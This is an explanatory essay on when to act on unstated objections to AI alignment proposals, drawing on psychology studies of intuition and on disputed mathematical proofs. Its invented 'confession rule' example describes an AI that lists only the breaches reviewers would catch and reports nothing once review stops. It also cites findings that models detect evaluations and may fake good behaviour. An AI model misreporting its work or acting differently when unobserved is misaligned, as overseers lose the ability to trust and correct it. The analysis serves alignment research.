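# Acting on objections to alignment proposals before the flaw can be stated

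## What is an objection that cannot yet be stated?

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what their makers, or humanity at large, intend. Researchers propose plans for doing this, and other researchers look for flaws in them. Sometimes a critic feels sure that a plan is wrong but cannot say which part fails. That judgement is an unstated objection. It may be the first sign of a real flaw, or it may come from habit, mood or dislike of the people involved, and the critic often cannot tell which at the time.

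Wei Dai, who has written about the dangers of AI for many years, described one such feeling in November 2025. On the 3rd, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) a move from a grant-making organisation to Anthropic to help design Claude's "constitution", the document that sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Dai had repeatedly asked for more philosophers to work on alignment, but felt "inexplicably bad" at the news. Dai woke one morning with an explanation and published it on 4 November in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai argued that company leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a safety problem that they understand remains open, so solving such problems brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems that they do not understand. Dai had really wanted philosophers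 to work on the problems that leaders do not understand, and to begin by making them easier to grasp.

Dai was cautious about linking the feeling to the reason, writing "I think my brain was trying to figure out why". That caution is right, because a good reason found afterwards need not be what caused the feeling. But once the reason was public, other people could argue with it. One commenter replied that a poor constitution was very unlikely to make Anthropic slow down, so if Carlsmith stayed away, the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. In the announcement, Carlsmith had already discussed several worries about taking such a job, including that Anthropic might be bad for the world on balance, that it was absorbing too many safety researchers, and that working there could bend a person's views. Carlsmith had also admitted doubt about whether the move was right,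 so someone who merely felt bad about it could have added nothing new for Carlsmith to answer.

### Why a trial run does not settle the matter

An alignment proposal is a plan for making an AI system, often one more capable than people, do what its makers or humanity intend. Carlsmith outlines one in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). Developers would get the AI to follow instructions when disobedience could do no great harm, and make sure that it was not faking good behaviour to mislead its testers. They would then have to ensure that it also obeyed when disobedience could be catastrophic, and write instructions that rule out the catastrophic acts. Carlsmith doubts that this is detailed enough to count as a plan, but it shows where the difficulty lies.

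A vague doubt about a new drug can wait for the trial. But testing directly whether a powerful AI would refuse a chance to seize control means giving it that chance, and if it accepts, nobody gets a second try. Developers therefore have to infer how the AI will behave on dangerous inputs from how it behaves on safe ones, which Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes." They may learn less from the safe inputs than they would like, because evaluators may be unable to judge long, complicated work and the AI may be trying to fool them. As the AI grows more capable, fewer inputs are safe, since even talking to a sufficiently good manipulator is a risk.

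Research from 2026 supports part of this. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that capable models can tell when they are being tested, which weakens any conclusion drawn from a good result. The researchers used two techniques to make simulated tests harder to tell from real use. In the first, the simulator drafts several possible next actions, improves them with advice from a copy of the model under test, and plays the most realistic one. In the second, the model runs inside the kind of software that surrounds a working coding agent. Combining the techniques worked better than using either alone, but the tests could still be told apart from real use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that safety techniques can fail outside the conditions in which they were tested, and that some bad behaviour may emerge only in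 deployment. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), as of May 2026 developers could reliably test their alignment methods only on models weaker than humans, whose misconduct is often easy to spot, and those methods may not work beyond human level.

Testing is still useful. Carlsmith points out that people can be confident a close friend would not kill them without ever having given the friend a chance to, and that the moon landing succeeded on the first attempt that mattered. A proposal has to work only on the dangerous inputs that the AI will meet. Experimenters can also run a vast number of varied trials on an AI, far faster and more cheaply than they could on people. Still, only argument can cover the gap between the last safe test and the first dangerous use. Unstated objections matter most there, because no experiment will soon settle them.

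### Three researchers and one proposal

An invented example helps to distinguish the states an objector can be in. Suppose a company has an AI that writes software, and wants to trust it with jobs too long for any person to check. The company proposes a confession rule, which requires the AI to list, after every job, whatever it did against its instructions. On short jobs, human reviewers search the work for breaches and reward the AI if its list contains everything they found. Once the lists have passed for six months, the company will stop reviewing, give the AI the long jobs and rely on its lists.

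Anna reads the proposal and is sure that it will not work, but when her colleagues ask which step she rejects, she cannot tell them. She agrees that the reviewers are competent, that the reward seems to go to honesty, and that six months is a fair trial, yet she remains convinced. She has only a sense that something is wrong, and her colleagues can do little with it except take into account that it comes from Anna.

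Boris has a general objection. He argues that when people reward a system more capable than they are, it will find an unintended way to earn the reward, because it can try more possibilities than they can foresee. If he is right, the confession rule and every other proposal of the same kind fail somewhere. He has not said where the confession rule fails, so the company does not know what to change, and it cannot check his claim by looking at the proposal alone.

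Chen looks at how the reviewers score. Suppose the AI breaks its instructions ten times during a job and the reviewers can find six of the breaches. A list of those six earns the full reward. An honest list of all ten earns no more, and it earns less if the reviewers mark down confessions they can't confirm. So the rewards give the AI no reason to confess more than people would have caught anyway. For six months the company sees lists that pass. Then the long jobs begin, nobody searches the work, and an AI that confesses only what people would catch hands in an empty list. Chen has located a flaw, because the proposal treats a passing list as evidence of full honesty and Chen has a concrete case in which it isn't.

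A located flaw is the most useful of these to the company and the easiest to repair. The company could secretly record everything the AI does on some short jobs, so that the company knows about all ten breaches, and reward the AI only if it lists all ten. Boris will still object that the AI might learn to recognise the recorded jobs. Anna can check her feeling again. If it goes away when she hears about the recordings, she has probably learned what it was about. Otherwise, it was about something else or didn't correspond to any flaw.

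Real disputes are less orderly. The reason Dai found was a general objection, since it counts against all work on problems that leaders already understand, and the post does not say which part of Carlsmith's job would speed anything up. One commenter on the post reported "alarm bells and red flags" at the form of the argument, which advises against a good deed because other people will respond to it badly, but added that this did not necessarily make the argument wrong. Another disputed one premise, that decision-makers hold back while a problem they understand remains unsolved. This commenter's counterexample was that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered a similar criticism by narrowing the argument to problems that do delay a release.

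### The illegible problem is a different thing

To a company director, Anna may sound much like someone with what Dai calls an illegible problem. These are problems that are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may release a system without solving them. Someone with an illegible problem can say what it is, but the audience cannot follow the explanation or cannot see why it should care.

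Dai published a list of examples, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, on 9 November 2025. One entry is that power granted by AI, such as power over future space colonies, might corrupt human values. Another is that human morality is often the result of status games that amplify random parts of what people value. Both can be stated in a line. When readers of the earlier post had asked for examples, Dai had explained that giving them was awkward because, if most people cannot see a problem, naming it mainly invites them to dismiss it.

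A flaw can be illegible to others even after someone has located it. Chen may explain the six breaches and the ten to a board that hears only that the lists passed for six months. Chen then needs a better explanation or a demonstration. Anna still needs to find out what she thinks, and presenting her objection more skillfully won't help until she does. The line between their positions can shift, though. Dai describes years of work as an effort to make problems more legible "to myself and others", and making a problem legible to oneself means turning an unstated objection into a stated one.

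The public half can take years, and it does not end in agreement. In the same list, Dai called the question of whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy still largely illegible, and hence neglected. Carlsmith took up that question in January 2026 in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, written in a personal capacity while at Anthropic. Carlsmith argued that advanced AIs will have to extend human concepts such as manipulation to cases that people have never faced and may not understand. The first commenter to reply, who links several of Dai's essays as their own earlier work, said that the essay understated the difficulties. For example, the commenter said that human evaluations do not look safe once a superhuman system is optimising against them. By then both sides had stated claims that a third person could examine.

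### What an objector can do, and how it can go wrong

Whether Anna should act on her feeling depends a good deal on what she would do, since her options vary in how much they burden other people.

- She can look harder. A week spent on the scoring rules, perhaps with a colleague who likes the proposal, costs little, and might turn her into Chen.
- She can work on something else. Dai reports that the considerations in the post had been "implicitly or intuitively" guiding Dai's own choice of problems before they surfaced as an argument.
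- She can warn colleagues that she distrusts the proposal and does not know why. This uses up their attention, and it may leave a suspicion hanging over a sound idea that its makers have no means of answering.
- She can ask for delay, say three more months of reviewing before the long jobs begin. The people waiting for those jobs pay for it, and a competitor may not wait.
- If she has a vote or the authority, she can block the proposal altogether.

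Dai had a reason to give by the time of writing, and did not go nearly as far as the last of these. When a commenter suggested that a person might go to Anthropic specifically to make obscure problems clear to its staff, Dai called it a good point and hoped Carlsmith would do more of that.

An objector can raise a false alarm, by objecting to a sound proposal, or make a miss, by not objecting to a flawed one. Suppose Anna reads twenty proposals, eight of them flawed, and feels uneasy about six of the flawed ones and three of the sound ones. She has raised three false alarms and made two misses. If she becomes more nervous and objects to fourteen, she may catch all eight flawed proposals, but then six of her objections are false alarms. She can trade misses for false alarms by objecting more readily, but to reduce both, she would have to get better at telling flawed proposals from sound ones.

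A reviewer who senses a flaw she cannot yet state will have trouble finding out how often she is right. When a company drops a sound proposal because of her false alarm, it never learns that the proposal would have worked. If she misses a real flaw, the company may find out only when the system fails, which for the most dangerous systems is too late to learn from.

This leaves the company without an easy policy. If it heard only objections that come with a reason, it would probably miss many flaws. The makers of a proposal have usually fixed the faults that somebody could point to, so the remaining ones likely include many that nobody can yet put into words. Anna was right about the confession rule, but a company with this policy would have gone ahead with it if Chen had been on holiday.

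The opposite policy, stopping whenever anyone has a strong enough feeling, gives every staff member a veto, including those with a grudge or a rival project. The halt would also have no natural end, because the makers of the proposal cannot rebut an objection that has no content. Feelings can also conflict. In the announcement that troubled Dai, Carlsmith gave reasons for thinking Anthropic good for the world on balance, then compared the present state of AI with and without the company and wrote, "I feel worse in the no-Anthropic case". Dai's feeling was about one person's job and Carlsmith's about a whole company, but they conflict, and a policy of obeying every such feeling offers no way to choose between them.

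## Can people sense a flaw before they can name it?

Listening to Anna makes sense only if people can sometimes detect a fault before they can describe it. Psychologists have studied this mostly with word puzzles and card games. These tasks are very different from reading an alignment proposal, but the experimenter knows the right answer and so can count wrong hunches as well as right ones.

### Three words and a missing fourth

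The word "sea" links "deep", "salt" and "foam", but no word links "dream", "ball" and "book". In 1990 Bowers and colleagues introduced a task using triads like these, in which people judge whether a linking word exists and try to name it. Zander, Öllinger and Volz recount in *Intuition and Insight* (2016) that people can tell linked triads from unlinked ones even when they can't name the linking word.

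Remmers, Zimmermann and colleagues later measured how well people do this in *Intuitive Judgments in Depression and the Role of Processing Fluency* (2020). They preregistered their hypotheses and gave the task to 35 hospital patients with depression and 35 healthy people. Each triad appeared for a second and a half. Participants then had two seconds to call it coherent or incoherent, and eight more to type the linking word if they had one. The researchers excluded the triads each participant solved. Of the remaining triads, the healthy group called 47% of the linked ones and 28% of the unlinked ones coherent. The patients' figures were 50% and 32%, although the researchers had expected them to do worse.

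So people can sense a link that they cannot name, though not very well. To estimate how useful this would be to a company, we can treat an unlinked triad as a flawed proposal and the answer "incoherent" as an objection. The healthy group objected to 72% of the flawed proposals and 53% of the sound ones, so an objection was about 1.4 times as likely when a proposal was flawed as when it was sound. This figure is the likelihood ratio. If Anna did this well on her twenty proposals, eight of them flawed, she would object to about six flawed ones and about six sound ones. Roughly half her objections would be right, compared with 40% if she chose proposals at random. In the earlier example she objected to six flawed proposals and only three sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 3, but nobody should assume that she is that good without seeing her record.

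Anna's unease may instead come from half-recognising a familiar kind of failure, which is more like sensing that a link is present. In that case, the same figures give a ratio of about 1.7. Both numbers come from people who looked at words for a second and a half. A researcher who has spent a week with a proposal may do much better, or she may have talked herself into believing there is a flaw.

Irrelevant features of the words also affected the answers. The patients saw links among pleasant words more readily than among unpleasant ones, and Remmers and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in this effect. In earlier experiments, people also called a triad coherent more often when its words stood out clearly from the background, but the 2020 study did not find this in its patients. If people can mistake pleasantness for coherence, a reader might well mistake a gloomy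 or irritating proposal for a flawed one.

The effect also occurs with pictures. *Intuition in the context of object perception* reports three experiments in which people did better than chance at telling broken-up drawings of real objects from randomly scattered lines, even when they did not consciously recognise the object. It is still unclear whether such people have no reason for their judgment or only an incomplete one. For example, someone who notices that salt and foam are both found at the beach, but runs out of time before naming the link, has a partial reason.

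It is also unclear whether hunches tend to develop into explanations. Macmillan's *Insightful Solutions Are Really Incremental*, a textbook figure on the Bowers experiment, presents the result as evidence that apparently sudden solutions build up gradually. If so, Anna may already be partway to Chen's discovery. Zander and colleagues note that most researchers treat insight as a separate, abrupt process, and that the two fields have rarely tested their ideas against each other. Dai's experience of waking up with an explanation would fit either account.

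### The card game

The best-known claim that people can choose well before they know why comes from a card-game experiment. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara and colleagues at the University of Iowa had players draw 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card in two of the decks won $100 of play money, and every card in the other two won $50, but some cards also carried a loss. Overall, players lost an average of $25 a card on the $100 decks and gained an average of $25 a card on the $50 decks. Players knew none of this at the start. One of the $100 decks was easy to mistake for a good one, because it paid out nine times before its first loss, which was $1,250.

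The experimenters stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew and felt about it. They also measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a rough sign of emotion. At about card 50, on average, players voiced a hunch that some decks were riskier, and at about card 80 they could explain why. The researchers reported that, before the hunch, players had already begun to prefer the good decks and their skin conductance had begun to rise when they were about to draw from a bad one. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious biases guide behaviour before conscious knowledge does. If so, Anna's unease could be a warning about something she has no conscious knowledge of.

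Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the questions had not revealed everything the players knew. The hypothesis is that bodily signals of emotion help to guide decisions. They ran the game with 40 undergraduates. Twenty answered the original open questions, and this group reproduced the statistically significant results of 1997. The other twenty answered specific questions. They rated each deck, estimated its average win or loss, and chose the deck they would want if they could draw from only one.

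At every interruption from card 20 on, most of the second group gave answers that favoured one of the two decks that had given them the best results so far. They identified the good decks more reliably in their answers than in their choices. Nearly all the players who were choosing well at a given moment could also rate the decks correctly, and most could give figures that justified the rating. One player's figures did not support her good choices, but she had given an adequate reason in words.

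The questions themselves may have taught the players something. The two groups did about equally well in the game, which suggests that any effect was small. But *Performance Under Stress* (2018), a study of the same game, points out that regularly asking people to assess the decks may push them towards deliberate reasoning. Maia and McClelland allowed that players might work out their estimates only when asked. They claimed that unconscious influences weren't needed to explain how people played, but did not claim to have ruled them out.

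Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, conceded that the new result undermined the usual way of looking for hidden knowledge, which was to ask people what they knew. They defended the larger theory on other grounds. Some patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain could say which decks were bad but kept drawing from them and never showed the warning response in the skin. The researchers also argued that healthy players' skin responses had started too early to be caused by conscious knowledge.

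Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, tested that last point by measuring skin conductance and asking questions in the same experiment. Half of their 32 participants answered the open questions and half answered the specific ones. After about 40 cards, most knew enough to guide their choices. Until then, their skin response before a draw did not differ between good and bad decks. They add that even in the 1997 study, the difference in this response between decks was not statistically significant.

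Some of the evidence they review points the other way. In an experiment by Persaud and colleagues, players bet on their own choices. Those who had answered specific questions began to bet sensibly sooner than the others, but they did not begin to choose the good decks any sooner, though they should have if choice simply followed knowledge.

The claim that people's bodies react to a bad deck before they have any conscious idea of it now has little support. Anna's case doesn't depend on that claim, because she knows that she objects. Her state is closer to that of the players in the hunch period. The review *Emotion-based learning* (2014) describes people in that period as having "conscious, but poorly formed impressions" of the task. They chose well in both the original experiment and its repetition, and the later work suggests that many of them could have said why if somebody had asked a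 better question.

Anna's colleagues asked her which step she rejected, and she had no answer. They might have learned more by asking how many of ten breaches she expected to see on a typical list, or whether she expected that number to change once the reviewers had left.

### Reasons that come afterwards

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how. The researchers went through particular incidents with them and worked out which signs they had been relying on. Published research had not yet described some of these signs, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and led to a training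 programme.

The nurses had been responding to something real that they could not at first put into words. But the story, like many about intuition, omits how many healthy infants also worried them. Without that number, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for a nurse's suspicion.

Asking people to explain a judgement can also produce reasons that had nothing to do with it. Maia and McClelland point to research by Nisbett and Wilson in which people explained their choices without mentioning the factors that seemed to have driven them. This can happen with anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimates toward it. Researchers ask some people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and others whether it costs more or less than $30,000, then ask both groups to estimate the average. Kahneman and Klein expect the two groups' estimates to differ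 by about $35,000, yet the people affected confidently deny that the first number influenced them. Similarly, a reviewer who first hears of a proposal from a colleague who despises it could pick up that dislike and sincerely give a technical reason for it.

The company can check a reason without knowing where it came from. It could check Chen's argument about the six breaches and the ten even if Chen had invented it to justify a bad mood rather than worked it out from the scoring rules. An objection's origin matters only while the objection is unstated, because the company can then judge it only by the objector's reliability.

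### When experience makes a hunch worth having

Late in the 20th century, the J. Paul Getty Museum in Los Angeles had the chance to buy an apparently ancient Greek statue worth several million dollars. Experts examined it for a year with advanced equipment and declared it authentic. A former curator of the Metropolitan Museum of Art doubted it at a glance, and so did other specialists, who felt that something was wrong but could not say what. Zander and colleagues present this as a model of strong intuition. They also report that nobody has entirely settled whether the statue is ancient or a modern forgery, so we cannot tell from this case whether the curator's feeling was right.

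When the answer is unknown, we have to judge a feeling by how the person came by it. Kahneman and Klein came to this question expecting to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals who rely on them successfully. They mostly agreed. Both accepted the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of skilled intuition as simply recognition, in which something in the situation cues a memory and the memory supplies the answer. A nurse recognises a sick infant much as a child recognises a dog, and neither needs to be able to list the signs.

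Skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable signs and a chance to learn them through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein say that if either is missing, a correct intuition can only be luck. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe broad agreement among researchers since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

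Occupations differ roughly as this would predict. A 1992 review by Shanteau found expertise among chess masters, test pilots, livestock judges, physicists and mathematicians, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. In Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, highly educated specialists were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Where the signs are weak, a simple formula tends to match or beat an experienced person. A review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, found the formula ahead in 63, no difference in 65, and the human ahead in 8. Part of the reason is that people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions. A company could at least check Anna's consistency by asking her about the proposal again next month.

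A person's confidence that a proposal is flawed is weak evidence that it is. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he knew each one and could predict how well the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling stayed as strong as before. According to Kahneman and Klein, sound and baseless intuitions feel the same, and confidence often reflects how well the available information fits together, even if that information is poor.

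In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people immediately feel that it costs ten. A few seconds' checking would reveal the mistake, yet about half the students at Harvard, MIT and Princeton got the puzzle wrong, as did up to 90% at less selective universities.

Experience can even train people in the wrong direction. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave the patients the disease and must have made his intuitions look accurate.

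### Does alignment research meet the conditions?

Some alignment research may teach people to sense a flaw before they can name it, because many researchers test techniques on existing models. Suppose Anna has spent years training models with rewards from human reviewers. Each time, she predicted how the model would behave and soon saw whether she was right. She could learn regularities this way, such as that a model gains nothing by being honest about things its reviewers will never discover. The confession rule has that weakness. If she has met it many times in other forms, her unease could be recognition like the nurses', and her colleagues would have reason to take it seriously before Chen explained anything.

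Anna's feedback is less clear than that of a chess player, who knows who won. A technique can appear to work because the model detected that it was being tested, a problem that *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* describes in recent models. Anna would then wrongly conclude that her doubts were mistaken, and would become worse at spotting the next case. The models also keep changing. Shanteau found that expertise develops more easily when the thing being judged stays the same, and intuitions about the models of two years ago may mislead someone who works with today's.

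It is much harder to learn to sense flaws in plans for systems that do not yet exist. Nobody has seen such a plan succeed or fail on the system it was written for, so nobody has had the practice that would turn a feeling about its outcome into a skill. A researcher can think about these plans for twenty years without seeing how any of them turns out. Long-range political forecasting has a similar problem, although alignment plans may follow more regular patterns, since a plan that rests on a contradiction will fail whatever happens.

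Researchers do have one substitute for results, which is each other's arguments. If Anna dislikes a plan and somebody later finds a flaw in it, she learns that her dislike was a response to a real flaw, or at least coincided with one. She learns much less when nobody finds a flaw, because the plan may be sound or the flaw may still be undiscovered. She will therefore hear about her successes far more often than her false alarms, and will probably overrate her intuition. If she is influential, she may also, like the typhoid doctor, help cause the failures she predicts. Her distrust could drive funding and good staff away from a plan, and the plan's poor progress would then seem to confirm her judgment.

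This is hard to manage because the same people often do both sorts of work. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, which they consider normal. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will do well commercially but unable to judge whether its shares are underpriced. Both the analyst and observers have trouble seeing where the skill stops. An alignment researcher who has predicted well how present models respond to training has earned some trust on that subject. A company, or the researcher, could easily extend the same trust to the researcher's feeling about a system ten times more capable.

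Klein puts slightly more emphasis than his co-author on the idea that recognising an unfamiliar situation is itself part of expertise. A physician, for example, may realise that a patient fits no known pattern and look for the real diagnosis. An experienced researcher might likewise be right that a plan would put an AI in a situation nobody has experience with. She would have noticed something important about the plan, but she would not know that it fails.

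A feeling about a plan can also be about its reasoning, and people get a lot of practice at judging reasoning. Mathematicians, who sometimes sense that a proof is bad before they find the error, are on Shanteau's list of true experts. Chen found the hole in the confession rule by comparing the score for six confessed breaches with the score for ten, which took no experience of superhuman AI. So before Anna's colleagues decide how much weight to give her unease, it would help to ask whether she doubts the plan's reasoning or is unsure how a machine that nobody has built would behave. She may be able to tell them that even if she can't say which step is wrong.

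## How has suspicion without a located error fared in mathematics?

Mathematicians usually find out eventually whether a proof is sound, which has confirmed some unexplained doubts and shown others to be wrong. We can't estimate a success rate from the famous cases, because people mostly remember the doubts that mattered. But the cases do show how much doubters could say at the time and how long it took to settle the question.

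### Frege's least obvious law

The German logician Gottlob Frege spent much of his career trying to derive arithmetic from pure logic. In the foreword to the first volume of *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (1893), he wrote that he could see only one place where readers might dispute his system, a principle called Basic Law V. He still considered it a law of logic and built on it.

The law is about extensions. The extension of a concept is, roughly, the collection of things that fall under it, and in Frege's system every concept has one. Basic Law V states that two concepts have the same extension exactly when the same things fall under both:

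ext(F) = ext(G) if and only if, for every x, F(x) ⇔ G(x).

This looks harmless. But in June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege with a contradiction, which takes only a few lines to derive from the law:

1. Let R be the concept "is the extension of some concept that it does not fall under", and let r be the extension of R.
2. Suppose that r falls under R. Then r is the extension of some concept F that r does not fall under. F and R have the same extension, so by Basic Law V the same things fall under both. Hence r does not fall under R, which contradicts the supposition.
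3. So r does not fall under R. But r is the extension of R, which makes r the extension of a concept that it does not fall under. That is the condition for falling under R, so r falls under R after all.

Frege's second volume was already at the printer when a letter from Russell showed him that his Basic Law V led to a contradiction. Frege added an afterword admitting that he had always known the law to be less self-evident than the others. After a disaster, people often remember having had doubts, so the afterword alone would prove little. But Frege had already identified the law as a possible point of dispute in the foreword to his first volume, published nine years before Russell's letter.

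Frege was better placed than Anna because he could name the part that worried him, though he could not say what was wrong with it. Disclosing his doubt was honest and took little effort, but it does not seem to have helped anybody find the flaw. Russell had reached the contradiction a year earlier while studying Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets, and only later saw that it applied to Frege's work. Even after Frege knew the flaw, he could not reliably tell how to fix it. He proposed a weaker law in the afterword, but the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski later showed that it fails too.

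### A $200,000 bet

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe that the classes differ, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling the question. On 6 August 2010, Vinay Deolalikar of HP Labs emailed a claimed proof that P≠NP to a group of experts. *Origin of the Buzz* (Friedman, 2010) reproduces the email.

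Within about three days, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had bet against Deolalikar's claimed proof, promising in *Putting my money where my mouth isn't* to add $200,000 to the prize if Deolalikar won it. Aaronson was on holiday, had not studied the 103 pages, and did not plan to read them unless experts told him he should. In an update, he conceded that he had not found the fatal flaw, but wrote that long experience with competent but failed attempts let him foresee how this one would end.

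Other people read Deolalikar's paper. He planned to describe every fast algorithm in a logical language in which a computation builds up its answer in stages, and he argued that each stage can connect only nearby parts of a problem. In the k-SAT problem, many variables must each be set to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving k variables. Deolalikar argued that the solutions to k-SAT are too entangled for such a staged process to find.

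On 9 August a commenter under Aaronson's post objected that the claim about nearby parts holds only if each stage records properties of single elements, whereas describing all fast algorithms requires relations between several elements. Three days later Lipton (2010), in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?*, published a letter from Neil Immerman, a leading expert on such languages, who made the same objection and added another. Deolalikar had assumed that because the final answer does not depend on the order in which the input lists its elements, no stage does either. Immerman pointed out that this does not follow. The argument needs both assumptions, but under them the language no longer covers all of P, so Deolalikar had shown at most that some weaker class of algorithms cannot solve k-SAT.

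Critics also found a difficulty in another part of the proof. The solutions of a related problem, XOR-SAT, are structured in much the same way, yet a method taught to first-year students solves it quickly. Deolalikar's reasoning seemed to apply equally well to XOR-SAT, in which case it would have proved, falsely, that XOR-SAT has no fast solution. On 15 August, Lipton's *The P≠NP Proof Is One Week Old* (2010) reported a consensus that both difficulties would be hard to avoid.

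Aaronson was right, but almost all claimed proofs of P≠NP fail, so someone who bet against every one of them unread would also have an excellent record. He disclaimed any special gift, writing in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, after the flaws were public, that many or most complexity theorists had reached the same conclusion just as fast but had been too cautious to announce it.

He also revealed that he had had reasons for the bet. The proof relied heavily on descriptive complexity, the study of which logical languages capture which classes of problem, and he had guessed that Deolalikar had misapplied a result about P from that field. The guess was correct, though he was "almost embarrassed" by how little understanding had gone into it. The guess is better evidence of skill than the bet, because the proof could have failed for a different reason. He apologised for betting money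 when he could have stated his reasons. If he had stated them, readers would have known where to look first.

The bet had merits as a way of acting on a hunch. Only Aaronson stood to lose by it, it stopped nobody from reading the paper, and Deolalikar could prove Aaronson wrong by being right. It still caused offence. One commenter called the post nasty and suggested that Aaronson simply say the argument was unlikely to stand. In *The ethics of scientific betting*, Aaronson then gave the offer an end date of 1 January 2019 to make clear that he was betting against one claim, not against a person indefinitely.

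### Six years of complaint about abc

The abc conjecture concerns sums a + b = c of whole numbers with no common factor. If d is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, then d is usually larger than c. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the only primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30. The conjecture is that c rarely exceeds d by much. More precisely, for every ε > 0, only finitely many such sums have c > d^(1+ε).

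Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof of the abc conjecture in August 2012, in four long papers that introduced his inter-universal Teichmüller theory. Few people could read it. That November, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that nobody has proved a theorem until they can convince other mathematicians, and that the person claiming the proof is responsible for convincing them. O'Neil was criticizing Mochizuki's conduct as an author, and left open whether any step was wrong.

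The complaints became more specific well before anyone claimed to have refuted the proof. Several number theorists reported getting stuck at the same place, the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. According to the magazine Inference (2019), Brian Conrad had assumed that refereeing would produce a revision to clear it up. Mochizuki's log of changes recorded a misprint corrected by deleting a parenthesis. Another critic, who had signed only as "PS", was Peter Scholze, winner of the Fields Medal in 2018 for work in a neighbouring area.

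These readers knew exactly which passage they could not follow. They didn't know whether the passage was wrong or they had failed to understand it, since even good readers can fail to follow a correct proof in an unfamiliar language. In March 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days with Mochizuki in Kyoto, but neither side persuaded the other. Mochizuki's argument compares quantities across many copies of the same mathematical objects. In a report published that September, Scholze and Stix argued that once one keeps track of how the copies correspond, the inequality that Corollary 3.12 should deliver becomes empty. Mochizuki replied that they had treated as identical copies that his theory must keep distinct, and so had refuted a simplified theory rather than his own.

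Six years passed between the announcement and a stated flaw, and stating it did not end the dispute. A journal run by Mochizuki's own institute published the papers in 2021. More recently, Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, argues that the proof is incomplete because Mochizuki never properly established that there are many distinct structures of the kind it compares, but that Scholze and Stix went too far in concluding that there cannot be many. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes a hardened quarrel that still divides the field. By contrast, Edward Nelson's 2011 claim that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict one another was settled quickly, because he accepted the subtle flaw that others pointed out and withdrew the claim.

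On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague, working closely with Claude, had proved the abc conjecture and many other famous results. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), he had so far released only the statements, with placeholders for the proofs. Woit (2026), in *The Singularity*, calls Mochizuki's work a "non-proof" and has no interest in discussing what the news means for it. The news has little logical bearing on that work, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. If the proof of abc holds up, it would show that the conjecture is true but would not resolve the dispute over Corollary 3.12.

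### Doubts that mathematics answered

Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the 20th century, got the much easier Monty Hall problem wrong. A game-show host hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. You pick a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets you switch to the remaining one. You should switch, because your first choice is right only one time in three, and whenever it's wrong, the car is behind the door you are offered.

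Erdős's friend Andrew Vázsonyi later described telling him in the 1990s that switching doors is the better choice in the Monty Hall problem. Erdős replied that this was impossible and that switching could make no difference. Vázsonyi drew a decision tree, but it did not convince him. Erdős grudgingly agreed after a computer simulation, but kept complaining that nobody had told him why switching helped. A few days later, the mathematician Ronald Graham gave him an explanation that satisfied him.

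Erdős wanted to understand the answer to the Monty Hall problem, and he treated his lack of understanding as a reason to think the answer false. An objector can easily mistake "I don't see why this is true" for "this is false." Erdős's intuition that switching doors makes no difference would have been right if the host had opened one of the other doors at random and happened to reveal a goat, because the car would then be equally likely to be behind either remaining door. An intuition like this can come from a real regularity and still be wrong because one sentence in the problem has changed.

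Doubts about the classification of finite simple groups took decades to answer. A group describes a set of symmetries mathematically, and the simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built, somewhat as whole numbers are built from primes. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The proof fills about 15,000 pages by many authors. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that it was complete.

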